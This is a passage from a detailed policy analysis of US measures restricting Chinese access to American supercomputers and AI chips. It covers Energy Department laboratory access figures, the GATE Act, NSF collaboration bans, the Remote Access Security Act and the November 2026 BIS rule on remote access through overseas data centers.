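The most widely cited numbers come from two letters that senators sent to Energy Secretary Chris Wright. Eleven senators signed the first on January 13, 2026 (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026). Cotton and Mike Lee sent the second on June 23 (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026).

| Number of Chinese nationals or uses | Fiscal year | What it counts | What it leaves out about supercomputers |
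|---|---|---|---|
| About 3,200 | 2024 | People approved for access to laboratory sites, information or technology | How many sought computing accounts |
| About 1,900 | 2025 | Short-term visits | Whether visitors used a computer |
| About 1,300 | 2025 | Long-term research assignments | Whether the work involved supercomputing |
| About 2,100 | 2025 | Formal employment | The same |
| More than 5,000 | 2025 | Physical and remote uses of the laboratories' user facilities | Which facilities, and how many people |

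The last figure is the most likely to mislead. It includes remote use as well as visits, and it may count some people more than once, since the senators wrote that Chinese nationals accessed the facilities more than 5,000 "times". Only a few of the department's more than two dozen user facilities are supercomputing centers. Most are instruments such as X-ray and neutron sources. The total could include a Chinese postdoctoral researcher in Boston who mails a sample to Brookhaven and controls the X-ray measurement over the internet.

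All five figures are also based on citizenship, so they do not distinguish a Chinese citizen employed by the University of Illinois from one employed by a military university in Changsha. The 2024 figure leaves out Chinese citizens with green cards. The 2025 figures cannot safely be added together, because a laboratory employee may also use its facilities and be counted twice.

Older numbers are also hard to interpret. The Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) reports that more than 8,000 Chinese and Russian citizens had access in fiscal 2023. This figure can't be compared directly with the 3,200 for the following year because it includes Russians. The same article refers to nearly 30,000 "trips" over three years, then counts most of those trips as 28,028 Chinese "nationals".

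In their June letter, Cotton and Lee asked how the department would reduce remote use, "given the Department's own finding that thousands of users operate remotely with limited oversight". If the department did find this, it is a real weakness, but the senators did not say how many of those users were Chinese or how many used a supercomputer.

### The House report and the GATE Act

In its December 2025 report, the committee counted about 4,350 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged Energy Department support and involved Chinese institutions. About 2,200 of them had a partner in what it calls China's defense research and industrial base. The committee used Digital Science's publication database, Dimensions (2025), grant records and Chinese-language documents.

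Its broad definition of the defense base includes military universities, weapons makers, and civilian universities that China's defense-industry agency helps run, such as Peking and Tsinghua. "Support" is also broad, since a paper may credit a laboratory's general operating contract when the authors only used an instrument there.

The committee concluded that the department had permitted people and institutions in the defense base to use its advanced computing resources, "directly or indirectly". One of its cases is a 2025 paper on alloys by scientists at the department's Ames laboratory, Iowa State University and two institutions in Wuhan. The paper's acknowledgments list computer time at NERSC among the support for the Ames work. The project therefore used a department supercomputer, and the Wuhan authors presumably benefited from the results, but the acknowledgments are not evidence that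 they had accounts.

In another case, Chinese nuclear weapons researchers with no American co-authors published a study of high-altitude nuclear explosions. They used simulation software that the University of Chicago had developed partly with money from the department's nuclear weapons agency. This case may be more worrying than the alloy paper, but revoking computer accounts would not have stopped the software from reaching China. The committee treats accounts, published results and open software as one failure to control "computational resources", although each would need a different remedy.

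The department did not immediately answer questions about the report, according to Klepper and Tang of the Associated Press. Its counterintelligence director, Jay Tilden, expressed an "unwavering commitment to research security" in testimony to another House committee that month (*Testimony of Jay Tilden*, 2025). Most public information about the department's reasons for hosting Chinese scientists comes from the committee that wrote the report, which is hostile to those reasons.

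According to the committee, officials relied on a 1985 presidential directive that fundamental research should generally stay unrestricted. Some argued that the United States learned as much from joint work as China did. Others said that Chinese scientists who saw how advanced the laboratories were would tell their colleagues at home, who would then give up competing. The committee called this last argument "stunningly naive", and it is the weakest of the three. The argument about mutual benefit is better, but the committee replied that nobody had studied whether American researchers gained data, equipment or skills they had lacked. The same objection applies to the committee's own count, which measures contact rather than harm. The committee's first recommendation beyond its own bill was that the department find out what damage the joint research had done.

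In their January 2026 letter, the eleven senators asked Wright for a simpler rule that would bar Chinese nationals from every laboratory site and from all laboratory information and technology. They were particularly worried about the Genesis Mission, a program President Trump launched in November 2025 to build what MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes as an integrated AI and supercomputing platform. Their letter gave no example of a Chinese citizen misusing it.

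The Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act would write a similar ban into law. Cotton introduced the Senate bill, *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2025), in March 2025, and Representative Pat Harrigan introduced a House version on August 13, 2026. The Free Beacon expected broad bipartisan support, but the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no cosponsors for Harrigan's bill.

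The U.S. House of Representatives' *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2026) would bar national laboratories from admitting citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba as visitors (30 days or less) or assignees (longer), unless they have green cards or US citizenship. Laboratories would also have to end access for those already approved. The energy secretary could waive the ban for a particular person after consulting the department's counterintelligence director and a senior FBI official, and would have to notify Congress within 30 days.

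The bill doesn't mention computers. It defines visitors and assignees as people who seek access to a laboratory's "premises, information, or technology", so it would cover a remote account on Frontier only if computing time counts as technology or the account gives access to laboratory information. The export regulations don't count computing time as technology, but the bill doesn't adopt their definition, and the department already treats remote accounts as access. The department would therefore probably apply the ban to remote accounts, though Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words to the bill.

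NTD's *US Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Ban Chinese Researchers From National Labs* describes a narrower limit that is already law. Since April 2025, it has restricted citizens and agents of four countries, including China, from entering non-public areas at the weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia). NTD's description suggests that theLIMIT applies to physical entry and not remote computing.

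### American research on Chinese supercomputers

US-funded research has also used Chinese supercomputers. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pentagon, Energy Dept. Nuclear Research Projects Tapped Sanctioned Chinese Communist Party Supercomputers* reports that 102 federally funded projects since October 2015 involved supercomputing centers on the Entity List. The foundation, a news service, checked reports of federally funded research against the names of five listed centers, in Beijing, Changsha, Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Tianjin. The Guangzhou center, which houses Tianhe-2, appeared in 68 of the 102 projects. The Defense Department funded at least 25 projects, and the Energy Department or its laboratories supported at least 77: 29 with Argonne, 26 with Oak Ridge and 22 with Los Alamos.

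The foundation's examples are papers whose authors thank a Chinese center for computing time. Unlike the ACCESS login menu, this is direct evidence that someone used the machine, but it doesn't identify who ran the job. All three laboratories said their own researchers had not used the Chinese machines, but they did not answer when the foundation asked whether Chinese co-authors had. Oak Ridge acknowledged that Chinese scientists had used one of its instruments and then analyzed the data on Chinese computers. Los Alamos said one of its scientists had written an open-source space-physics code and joined a paper as co-author to make sure the code was working properly.

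The count of 102 also gives every paper the same weight, whether the calculation took an hour or a month. BIS listed the Shenzhen center only in 2021, and the foundation did not say whether it had excluded earlier papers. It may also have missed papers that did not name the computer used. Still, the practice looks uncommon. Even if all 77 Energy Department projects had appeared in the two years that the House committee studied, they would have made up less than 2 percent of the department's joint papers with China.

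The House report adds five more recent examples. One is a 2025 paper on nuclear fission by researchers at Michigan State and Peking University, who did the computations on Tianhe-1A. Another includes thanks to the center in Zhengzhou. The committee says BIS listed that center in 2015, but BIS listed it in 2021.

None of this was necessarily illegal. The Entity List restricts what Americans send to a listed organization, but not the calculations they get back. An American might well need a license to send the Guangzhou center an unpublished program, but would not need one to send published code.

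The risks of using Tianhe-2 are that data or code sent to a machine with military users may be copied, and that joint work helps a listed center build its expertise. Unlike Chinese access to American machines, this use gives China no American computing power. ExchangeMonitor's *Senate Energy chair Lee seeks answers on lab researchers using Chinese computers* (2025) reports that Lee raised the danger of interception when he wrote to the directors of the three laboratories in March 2025. He also asked whether researchers had to disclose their use of foreign supercomputers and whether the laboratories would make disclosure mandatory. A disclosure rule would take little effort, and it would give a better count of how often researchers use these machines than a search of acknowledgments can.

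### NSF's ban and the Pentagon's list

On July 8, 2026, NSF announced that it would stop funding collaboration with organizations on 12 US government lists. Ohio State University told its researchers that the leading scientists on an NSF project could not work with a listed organization on that project. They also could not hold a position at a listed organization or accept research support from one during the award. They would have to certify compliance when they applied, according to the University of Rochester's *NSF Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities*.

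Until then, NSF had weighed the risks and benefits of each collaboration. Moolenaar called the change "commendable and commonsense" (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). *Science* reported that the change would cover nearly all Chinese research institutions (excerpted in Society of Environmental Journalists, *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*).

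The ban would go further than the rules on university supercomputers, which bar people affiliated with listed organizations from using NSF-funded machines. An NSF-funded chemist could not plan a joint project with the center in Guangzhou even if all the computing were done there, and free time on Tianhe-2 would probably count as research support. But the policy does not apply to the Energy Department, which supported three-quarters of the 102 projects counted.

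NSF planned to apply the ban in fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. The law firm Steptoe's analysis, *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*, says that the announcement gave no exact date and that it was unclear whether the ban would cover existing awards. The University of South Alabama's *Research Security* says that NSF had begun adding the restrictions before the full policy took effect.

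The Defense Department makes one of the 12 lists under Section 1286 of the 2019 defense authorization act. It may not fund research at any institution that works with a Chinese university on this list, according to *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In August 2026 the department said it would investigate 30 American universities for such ties. On October 19 it announced that its audits had ended more than 80 collaborations, according to *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee did not say how many involved computing.

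Moolenaar had asked the department that month to add 58 Chinese universities, including Tsinghua, and 62 laboratories to the 1286 list. ACCESS and the NSF-funded centers already exclude people associated with organizations on that list, so researchers at newly listed universities would lose eligibility for supercomputing time without any change to the ACCESS rules. Moolenaar has also proposed the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act, which would extend the ban on funding such collaborations to every federal agency.

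### Objections to the limits

American universities argue that they already have safeguards. According to the House committee's summary, the Association of American Universities holds that most researchers act in good faith, violations are rare, and more rules would stifle international work. The committee responds that the safeguards rely on forms that scientists fill in themselves and universities rarely check. Its criticism of the forms is fair, but a ban that relies on certification has the same weakness.

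The lists are also an imprecise guide to research risk. The University of California, San Francisco reminds its researchers that the government created them under different laws and for different purposes. Some were written to restrict investment or exports, so a listing does not mean that officials have judged joint research with that organization to be dangerous. But using the lists spares each university from investigating every Chinese partner, and NSF gives lighter administration as one of its reasons for using them.

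Limited enforcement capacity is a problem for both sides. The senators say that Chinese scientists are arriving faster than counterintelligence staff can vet them, and that China hides their affiliations. The House committee found that the office vetting university grants had two contract analysts who worked in Chinese, and that nobody checked projects after the money was awarded. Understaffing supports the case both for hiring analysts and for a rule based on citizenship, which officials can check on a passport. The GATE Act's waivers would still require some vetting, because someone would have to judge each exception.

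A citizenship rule also covers the wrong people in some cases. The GATE Act would bar a Chinese doctoral student in Illinois with no military ties, but not a French engineer employed by China's National University of Defense Technology. NSF's lists would bar the engineer but not the student. Cotton and Lee defend using citizenship by pointing to a Chinese law that, they say, obliges every citizen to help the intelligence services wherever they live. If that is the danger, the exemption for green card holders is hard to justify, since they are still Chinese citizens.

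The Chinese government objects to the limits as a whole. On October 23, 2026, its Commerce Ministry said that Washington was "essentially coercing US research institutions to take sides" and would weaken its own science, according to The Straits Times' *China says US should stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions*. In July, the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily had predicted in *NSF's China-related Entity Ban Severely Undermines China-US Sci-Tech Cooperation* (2026) that American scientists would also avoid permitted work with China for fear of breaking the rules. Beijing has an obvious interest in keeping access open, but the prediction is plausible because a researcher who misjudges a partner's status risks losing federal money. American researchers would lose too. The project in the fission paper, for instance, used a Chinese machine for its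 computing, and without that partnership the Americans would have had to find the time elsewhere or do without the calculation.

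## The Remote Access Security Act and the case for and against it

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to control the use of American technology over a network, even if the hardware never leaves the United States. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the current House version, H.R. 2683, in April 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it two days later by 51 votes to 0, according to the legislation tracker Open States.

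On January 12, 2026, Lawler moved to suspend the rules and pass the bill, as the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows. The House uses this procedure for widely supported measures because it limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. Members debated the bill for almost 14 minutes and passed it 369 to 22. All 22 opponents were Republicans, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). Another 39 members did not vote, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*.

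### What the House version would authorize

ECRA gives BIS power over exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. The U.S. Congress's *Remote Access Security Act*, as the House passed it, would add remote access as a separate activity. Remote access would take place when:

- a foreign person gets access to an item that is subject to US jurisdiction under ECRA
- the person uses a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service
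- the person is somewhere other than where the item is
- the Secretary of Commerce has determined that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy

Because of the last condition, the bill would ban nothing by itself. On the day it became law, a cloud company in Virginia could still rent H100s to a customer in Beijing, because the Secretary would not yet have made a determination and BIS would not have written a license requirement. The bill's text keeps remote access separate from exports, although Tan describes it as redefining exports to include remote access. The existing license requirement for shipping an H100 to Beijing would therefore not automatically extend to renting one out.

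The law firm Freshfields also notes in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) that the bill names no items or countries. BIS could apply it to a wide range of items under the EAR, or only to one type of chip, group of customers or use. Baker McKenzie infers from the "serious risk" test that BIS might not control every cloud service. That is likely, but "could" is a low bar, so the Secretary would not have to show that anyone had misused the item.

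The bill does not define "foreign person" because ECRA already does. ECRA's definition covers people who are not US citizens, green card holders or protected persons such as refugees, and organizations that are not incorporated or organized to do business in the United States. A Japanese university and a Chinese doctoral student in Illinois are therefore both foreign persons. A ByteDance subsidiary incorporated in California is not, although a ByteDance engineer in Beijing who logged in through the subsidiary's account would be.

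BIS could require providers to get a license before giving a foreign person access, and could refuse the license or attach conditions, as it does for exports. ECRA's penalties would also apply. Willful violations are crimes punishable by fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. For civil violations, BIS can impose a fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, or $2.4 billion for a rental the size of Tencent's $1.2 billion deal in Japan. It could also bar violators from using controlled items remotely or providing access to them. Baker McKenzie notes that BIS could bring cases against foreign companies as well as American ones.

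The definition could cause trouble because it covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", which describes the user's state of mind, although the provider is the company most likely to face a penalty. Under the bill, prosecutors must still prove the same state of mind as before for a criminal conviction. But a provider that carelessly overlooked a customer's Chinese parent company might still face a civil fine, depending on how BIS wrote its regulations.

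BIS would have to inform two congressional committees about planned regulations, including their likely economic effects, but would not need the committees' approval.

### The narrower Senate version

Senators Dave McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons, two Republicans and two Democrats, introduced S. 3519, the Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), on December 17, 2025. They argued in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from McCormick's office, that ECRA does not explicitly address remote access. Their version would also leave the restrictions to BIS, but it would give the agency much less discretion.

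| | H.R. 2683 (House) | S. 3519 (Senate) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under ECRA jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | A "foreign person of concern" |
| User's location | Anywhere other than where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| Type of connection | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) |
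| Risk test | Use "could pose a serious risk" | Use "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
| Expiry | None | Ten years after enactment |

The Senate bill defines cloud infrastructure using the definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that sets technical standards. NIST divides cloud services by how much the customer controls. IaaS gives the most control, since the customer can even install an operating system. With platform as a service, the provider manages the machines and the customer runs its own programs on them, using tools the provider supports. With software as a service, the customer uses only the provider's finished application.

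The Senate bill would therefore apply if a developer rented 1,000 H100s as bare servers and trained a model on them, but probably not if it uploaded its data and code to a managed training service running on the same chips. IAPS recommends closing this gap by adding PaaS, specifically including managed services for training, fine-tuning or running AI models. This is sensible because the product category makes little difference to the finished model.

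The House version has no such gap, but it would also cover ordinary software services. BIS could use it to reverse the 2014 advisory opinion on programs that foreign customers run on American servers. IAPS says the House bill might affect remote use of chip-design software and American AI models. The Commerce Secretary has already told Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that it needs a license to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. IAPS says it is unclear whether that requirement covers someone who only uses a model over the internet, though Anthropic shut off access as if it did. The House bill would give BIS a clearer legal basis for controlling such use. IAPS thinks Congress should set careful limits if it wants BIS to have this power.

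The Senate's definition of "foreign person of concern" covers the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and companies that are located, headquartered or have an ultimate parent in those countries. It also covers any person "subject to the jurisdiction" of one of those governments. It is unclear whether this includes a Chinese citizen living in Paris, whom China may regard as subject to some of its laws. The list of countries is shorter than the one in the chip rules. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries covered by BIS's November rule, including Cuba.

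The two risk tests also differ. The Senate bill's examples of a demonstrated risk include training a model that makes chemical or nuclear weapons substantially easier to obtain, automates cyberattacks or evades human control. They also include access to offensive cyber tools and surveillance designed to undermine human rights. The list doesn't mention simulating a warhead, although it is not exhaustive. The bill doesn't specify whose use of the item has to demonstrate the risk, so BIS might be able to cite a dangerous model that an American company had trained on H100s, without any evidence about Chinese renters.

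The bill the House passed is broader than the U.S. Congress's 2024 version, which was limited to the Commerce Control List and gave AI training as an example of a serious risk. An April 2, 2025, draft from Rep. Lawler's office, *Remote Access and Security Act* (2025), removed that limit and also covered "any other form of access specified in regulations". The House removed this catch-all before passing the bill but did not restore the limit.

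### Status in late 2026

The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had S. 3519. In January, Baker McKenzie thought the Senate might pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. On November 17, ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reported that the bill had yet to clear the Senate.

The other route is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. In June 2026 Lawler submitted the House text to the House Rules Committee as an amendment to the bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The House could debate and vote on only the amendments the committee selected, and it is unclear whether Lawler's was among them. The House passed its defense bill on July 22, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Effort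 to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (2026).

The Senate had not begun debating its own defense bill by early November. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a motion to start debate failed on July 14 by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reports that negotiators were working on a final bill in November. They could still include the Remote Access Security Act in it.

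The Remote Access Security Act will lapse if it does not become law before the next Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. Democrats will then hold majorities in both chambers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). A new version would probably find support in both parties, since every Democrat who voted on the House bill supported it and two of the four Senate sponsors are Democrats.

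Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill would give providers clearer legal grounds for reporting a suspicious training run but would not require them to look for one.

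BIS has used its existing powers to restrict some rentals, through the November 2026 rule on chips in overseas data centers. The Remote Access Security Act would still matter for machines inside the United States, where there may be no export for BIS to control.

### The arguments over restricting rental

Supporters of the bill think it makes no sense to stop a Chinese company from buying a chip but let it use the same chip over the internet. Gottheimer said adversaries should not be able to dodge the controls "by simply renting what they can't buy". According to Tan, Lawler has called cloud rental the "weakest link" in the export controls.

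They also argue that the amounts are large. IAPS estimates that rentals could increase China's access to advanced AI computing by at least 60 percent in 2026. This assumes that China remotely uses the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which implies about 1.1 million from all other sources. The five reported deals with known chip counts add up to less than a quarter of the 670,000, and most of those chips were still planned or under consideration. The true total could easily be higher than the reported deals, but "at least" is too strong for an estimate that depends on unconfirmed capacity.

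Tan also argues that renting advanced chips to Chinese competitors may help them catch up, at lower cost, with American AI developers that have spent billions of dollars on their models. Nvidia answers that access to American computing keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Tan adds that controls on rental would improve Washington's bargaining position, because Beijing has less reason to make concessions for chips when its companies can rent better ones abroad.

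Critics worry about the cost to providers, which would need staff and time to check customers and would lose revenue if customers went elsewhere. For the largest documented rentals, much of the direct loss would fall on foreign companies, such as Tencent's Japanese provider and the British company Nscale, and on Nvidia as their supplier. American cloud companies have more at stake in the rentals inside the United States that the bill would newly allow BIS to control, but there is little public information about how much those rentals are worth. These companies are also investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to Tan.

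Other governments may object too. Southeast Asian countries would lose business because of American rules about data centers on their territory. China could retaliate, as it did in 2025 by imposing sweeping controls on rare earths after the United States extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. Tan notes that China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need. That precedent is serious, but the 2025 American rule affected many more kinds of goods than a control on AI computing would, and Beijing was also responding to heavy tariffs.

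Universities could face a burden that neither bill's sponsors emphasize. Under the House version, a Chinese doctoral student who logs in to an Illinois supercomputer from her apartment across town is a foreign person using an item from another location, so BIS could require a license if the Secretary made a determination about the machine's chips. The Senate version would not cover her while she was in the country. It might not cover her abroad either, because a university that lets users submit jobs to a shared machine may not be providing IaaS. The Association of American Universities has objected to further research-security rules in general. BIS could exempt academic users or small jobs, but the House bill wouldn't require it to.

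Several proposals would narrow the controls. IAPS would limit the bill to items on the Commerce Control List. Tan suggests starting with strict identity checks for companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and auditing other customers only when they rent more than a set amount of computing. BIS would examine license applications only for clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. This would spare companies storing payroll records and students using eight chips for a weekend. It would also leave smaller rentals available for military work that needs less computing, such as adapting an existing model to analyze intelligence.

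### Rented chips can be switched off

A company that rents an H100, unlike one that owns it, can lose access when the contract ends or the provider cuts it off. Some critics therefore see rental as the less dangerous way for China to get computing, and as a source of leverage that the US government should save for a more serious threat. In Tan's account of their argument, the government can use this leverage only once, so acting too early would give it up for a small immediate gain and push China to make more of its own chips.

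A cutoff would be more useful against inference than against training. Inference needs chips continuously, so a company serving a chatbot from Malaysia would be affected immediately. Training produces a model file that the customer can keep after losing access to the chips. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 in less than two months, on a less powerful cluster than the one INF Tech rents in Indonesia. A customer with a cluster like INF Tech's could finish training a comparable model before BIS had written a rule to stop it.

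The government also needs legal authority to cut off remote access, and its power over chips already in American data centers is limited. Keeping a cutoff in reserve is therefore an argument for passing the bill and delaying the regulations. Tan recognizes that the authority alone could help in negotiations, even if BIS did not use it. Neither version of the bill contains a statutory ban, which would have removed the option to wait.

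Critics also say that rental lets American intelligence agencies watch what Chinese developers do. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor customers' work, but Tan writes that they are technically able to, and surveillance law lets the government collect information from American providers about foreigners abroad. The argument is stronger for rentals from Amazon in Virginia than for rentals from Aolani in Malaysia. Tan thinks Chinese companies rent outside the United States partly to avoid American surveillance, and if he is right, Washington gets the least information from the largest known rentals.

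### Finding the customer behind the account

A license requirement for Chinese customers works only if providers can recognize them. Reuters examined procurement records in 2024 and found that all four institutions that named Amazon's cloud as a source dealt with Chinese intermediaries. According to Tan, customers can also hide by using a shell company with an anonymous owner, disguising their location with a virtual private network, or dividing their computing among several data centers so that no single provider sees the total.

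The methods work better for some customers than others. Shenzhen University's $28,000 purchase is easy to miss among thousands of small accounts. ByteDance's plan for 36,000 chips in Malaysia required a new installation worth over $2.5 billion, which no provider would build for an anonymous tenant. The hardware supplier Aivres also knew about INF Tech, because it had found the company as a customer before selling the racks. In both cases the provider knew whom it was serving, and lawyers then understood the law to allow the rental.

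Dividing the work also has technical drawbacks. The chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly, and data moves much more slowly between cities than within one building. Developers can reduce the amount of data exchanged, but that makes training more complicated and may make it less efficient. Inference and small experiments are much easier to split because each job can run separately. A size threshold would therefore catch large training runs more reliably than it would catch the same amount of computing used for smaller jobs.

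Ownership can be harder to establish than identity. A provider may know that its customer is a Singapore company without knowing who controls it. Investigations can also take years, as the case of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed shows. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. American agents and Singapore police inspected its sites, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026. That month Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed.

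Investigators in that case were trying to find out whether physical chips had gone to China, which they can partly check by counting servers. For a remote customer, they would have to rely on contracts, payments and login records, many of them held by foreign companies. Tan notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found that hardware enforcement alone strains BIS's resources. Most of the enforcement work would fall to the providers.

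Some of the industry appears to think that checks on large customers are possible. Nvidia has indicated that it won't sell to companies that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese customers, according to ABP Live, which cites CNBC. Such a policy relies on these companies to count their Chinese customers and report the number truthfully, but they have a reason to understate it because a high number could cut off their supply of chips.

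Checking what customers are running would be more intrusive than checking who they are. A provider can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long without opening the customer's files. To tell a weapons project from a medical one, the provider might have to examine code and data that customers expect it to keep private. Controls based on the customer's parent company and the amount of computing would avoid most of this intrusion, but they would treat harmless and dangerous projects alike.

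### Whether customers would switch suppliers

If the United States restricted rental, Chinese customers would have to find computing elsewhere, and the data center operators that served them would need other tenants or other chips. Critics fear that both groups would turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Foreign operators might prefer a less powerful chip that came without American identity checks, and a country that built its data centers around Chinese chips might also adopt Chinese technical standards.

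There are too few Chinese chips for a large switch in the short term. Huawei's output is limited, and Tan says that Chinese providers have a severe shortage of chips to export. Reuters reported that Chinese customers hurried to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad when they expected new American restrictions in late 2026, which suggests that they value Nvidia's chips. They would have had less reason to do this if they had an equally good domestic supplier.

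The longer-term risk is harder to dismiss, because Huawei's output may grow considerably over the five to seven years that many Chinese rental contracts in Southeast Asia last. Tan cites a forecast that the region's market for shared data center space will grow 42 percent faster than the rest of the world's over a similar period. An operator planning a building for 2030 could reasonably wonder whether it could still rent American chips to its biggest customers. But Beijing is already pressing Chinese technology companies to use domestic chips, so some of the shift to Chinese chips would happen without American controls on rental, and the open question is how much the controls would speed it up.

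If BIS restricts only overseas operators, Chinese customers could try to rent from data centers in the United States instead. Tan therefore argues for restricting access to overseas and US data centers at the same time, which BIS would find difficult without the bill.

### Selling H200s while restricting rentals

Washington has also been willing to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has the same total processing performance as the H100 and more memory. Such sales make it harder to argue for the bill on the grounds that a three-month rental of a similar chip is too dangerous, because a Chinese company that buys an H200 can use it without an American provider's knowledge and keep using it after relations deteriorate.

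The size of the inconsistency depends on how many chips China has received. Each sale needs an American license, and in practice Beijing's permission, before Nvidia can deliver. The figure of 400,000 H200s from January 2026 counts the chips China approved for import, not American licenses or chips delivered. ECRA keeps license applications confidential unless the Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest, and both versions of the bill would extend that confidentiality to applications for remote access. Even a complete record of licenses would give only an upper limit on licensed deliveries, because a buyer can cancel an order and Beijing can block it.

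If all 400,000 chips arrived, they would provide far more computing than the five reported rental deals, but about 60 percent as much as the 670,000 H100 equivalents in IAPS's estimate. The evidence on rentals is too weak to show which route gives China more computing.

Supporters can answer part of the objection by arguing that a government can consistently sell an older chip and restrict rental of a newer one. When BIS issued its November rule, Moolenaar said in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that "our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The H200 was no longer among the most advanced, and many of the reported rentals involve B200s, which have more than twice its TPP. Tan adds that controlling rentals would make H200 licenses more valuable in negotiations, because Chinese companies would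 have fewer alternatives.

That answer does not justify a stricter rule for rented H200s than for purchased ones. Under the bill, BIS could license a rental to a Chinese company on the same terms as a sale, or on easier terms because the provider can end the rental. Neither version of the bill would require BIS to do so.

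## The November 2026 rule on remote access

On November 16, 2026, with the Remote Access Security Act still pending in the Senate, BIS filed a rule on remote access under its existing powers. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before BIS had considered public comments. It makes the supply of chips to a foreign data center depend on how much computing the center rents to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to five more countries, regardless of how the chips will be used.

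The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* cites a Politico report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed the rule through.

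### How Section 744.24 works

The rule adds Section 744.24 to the EAR. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a foreign data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, the same test BIS has applied to chip buyers since 2023. The requirement applies to "any destination worldwide", as the National Law Review quotes it, so it covers data centers in Tokyo and London as well as Malaysia. It does not cover data centers inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported.

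The rule controls the chips in entry 3A090, except high-bandwidth memory, as well as servers that contain those chips and related software and technology. The chips remain controlled even when built into a foreign product. Morrison Foerster explains that companies cannot use the EAR's exemption for foreign-made goods with little American content if they know of a prohibited use anywhere in the supply chain.

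BIS counts the computing that covered companies can use, not the size of the data center. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese customers and stay below the threshold. The rule refers to "companies" in the plural, so the total apparently includes every covered customer at the site. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 80 H100s from one operator, the total is 800, and the operator's next delivery of chips would need a license.

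The threshold also applies to "access", which is awkward to measure for ordinary cloud accounts. If BIS counts everything a customer could use, a very small purchase, such as the Fujian college's account with access to 4,000 A100s, might exceed the threshold. If it counts only what the customer has reserved, an operator could stay under the threshold by selling large bursts of computing without a reservation.

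An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one customer's chips between buildings. BIS counts "linked data centers" together, meaning those that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". A digital link is enough. But the definition appears to leave out unconnected sites. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of three separate operators without exceeding the threshold at any of them, though it would have trouble using all 2,100 chips for a single training run.

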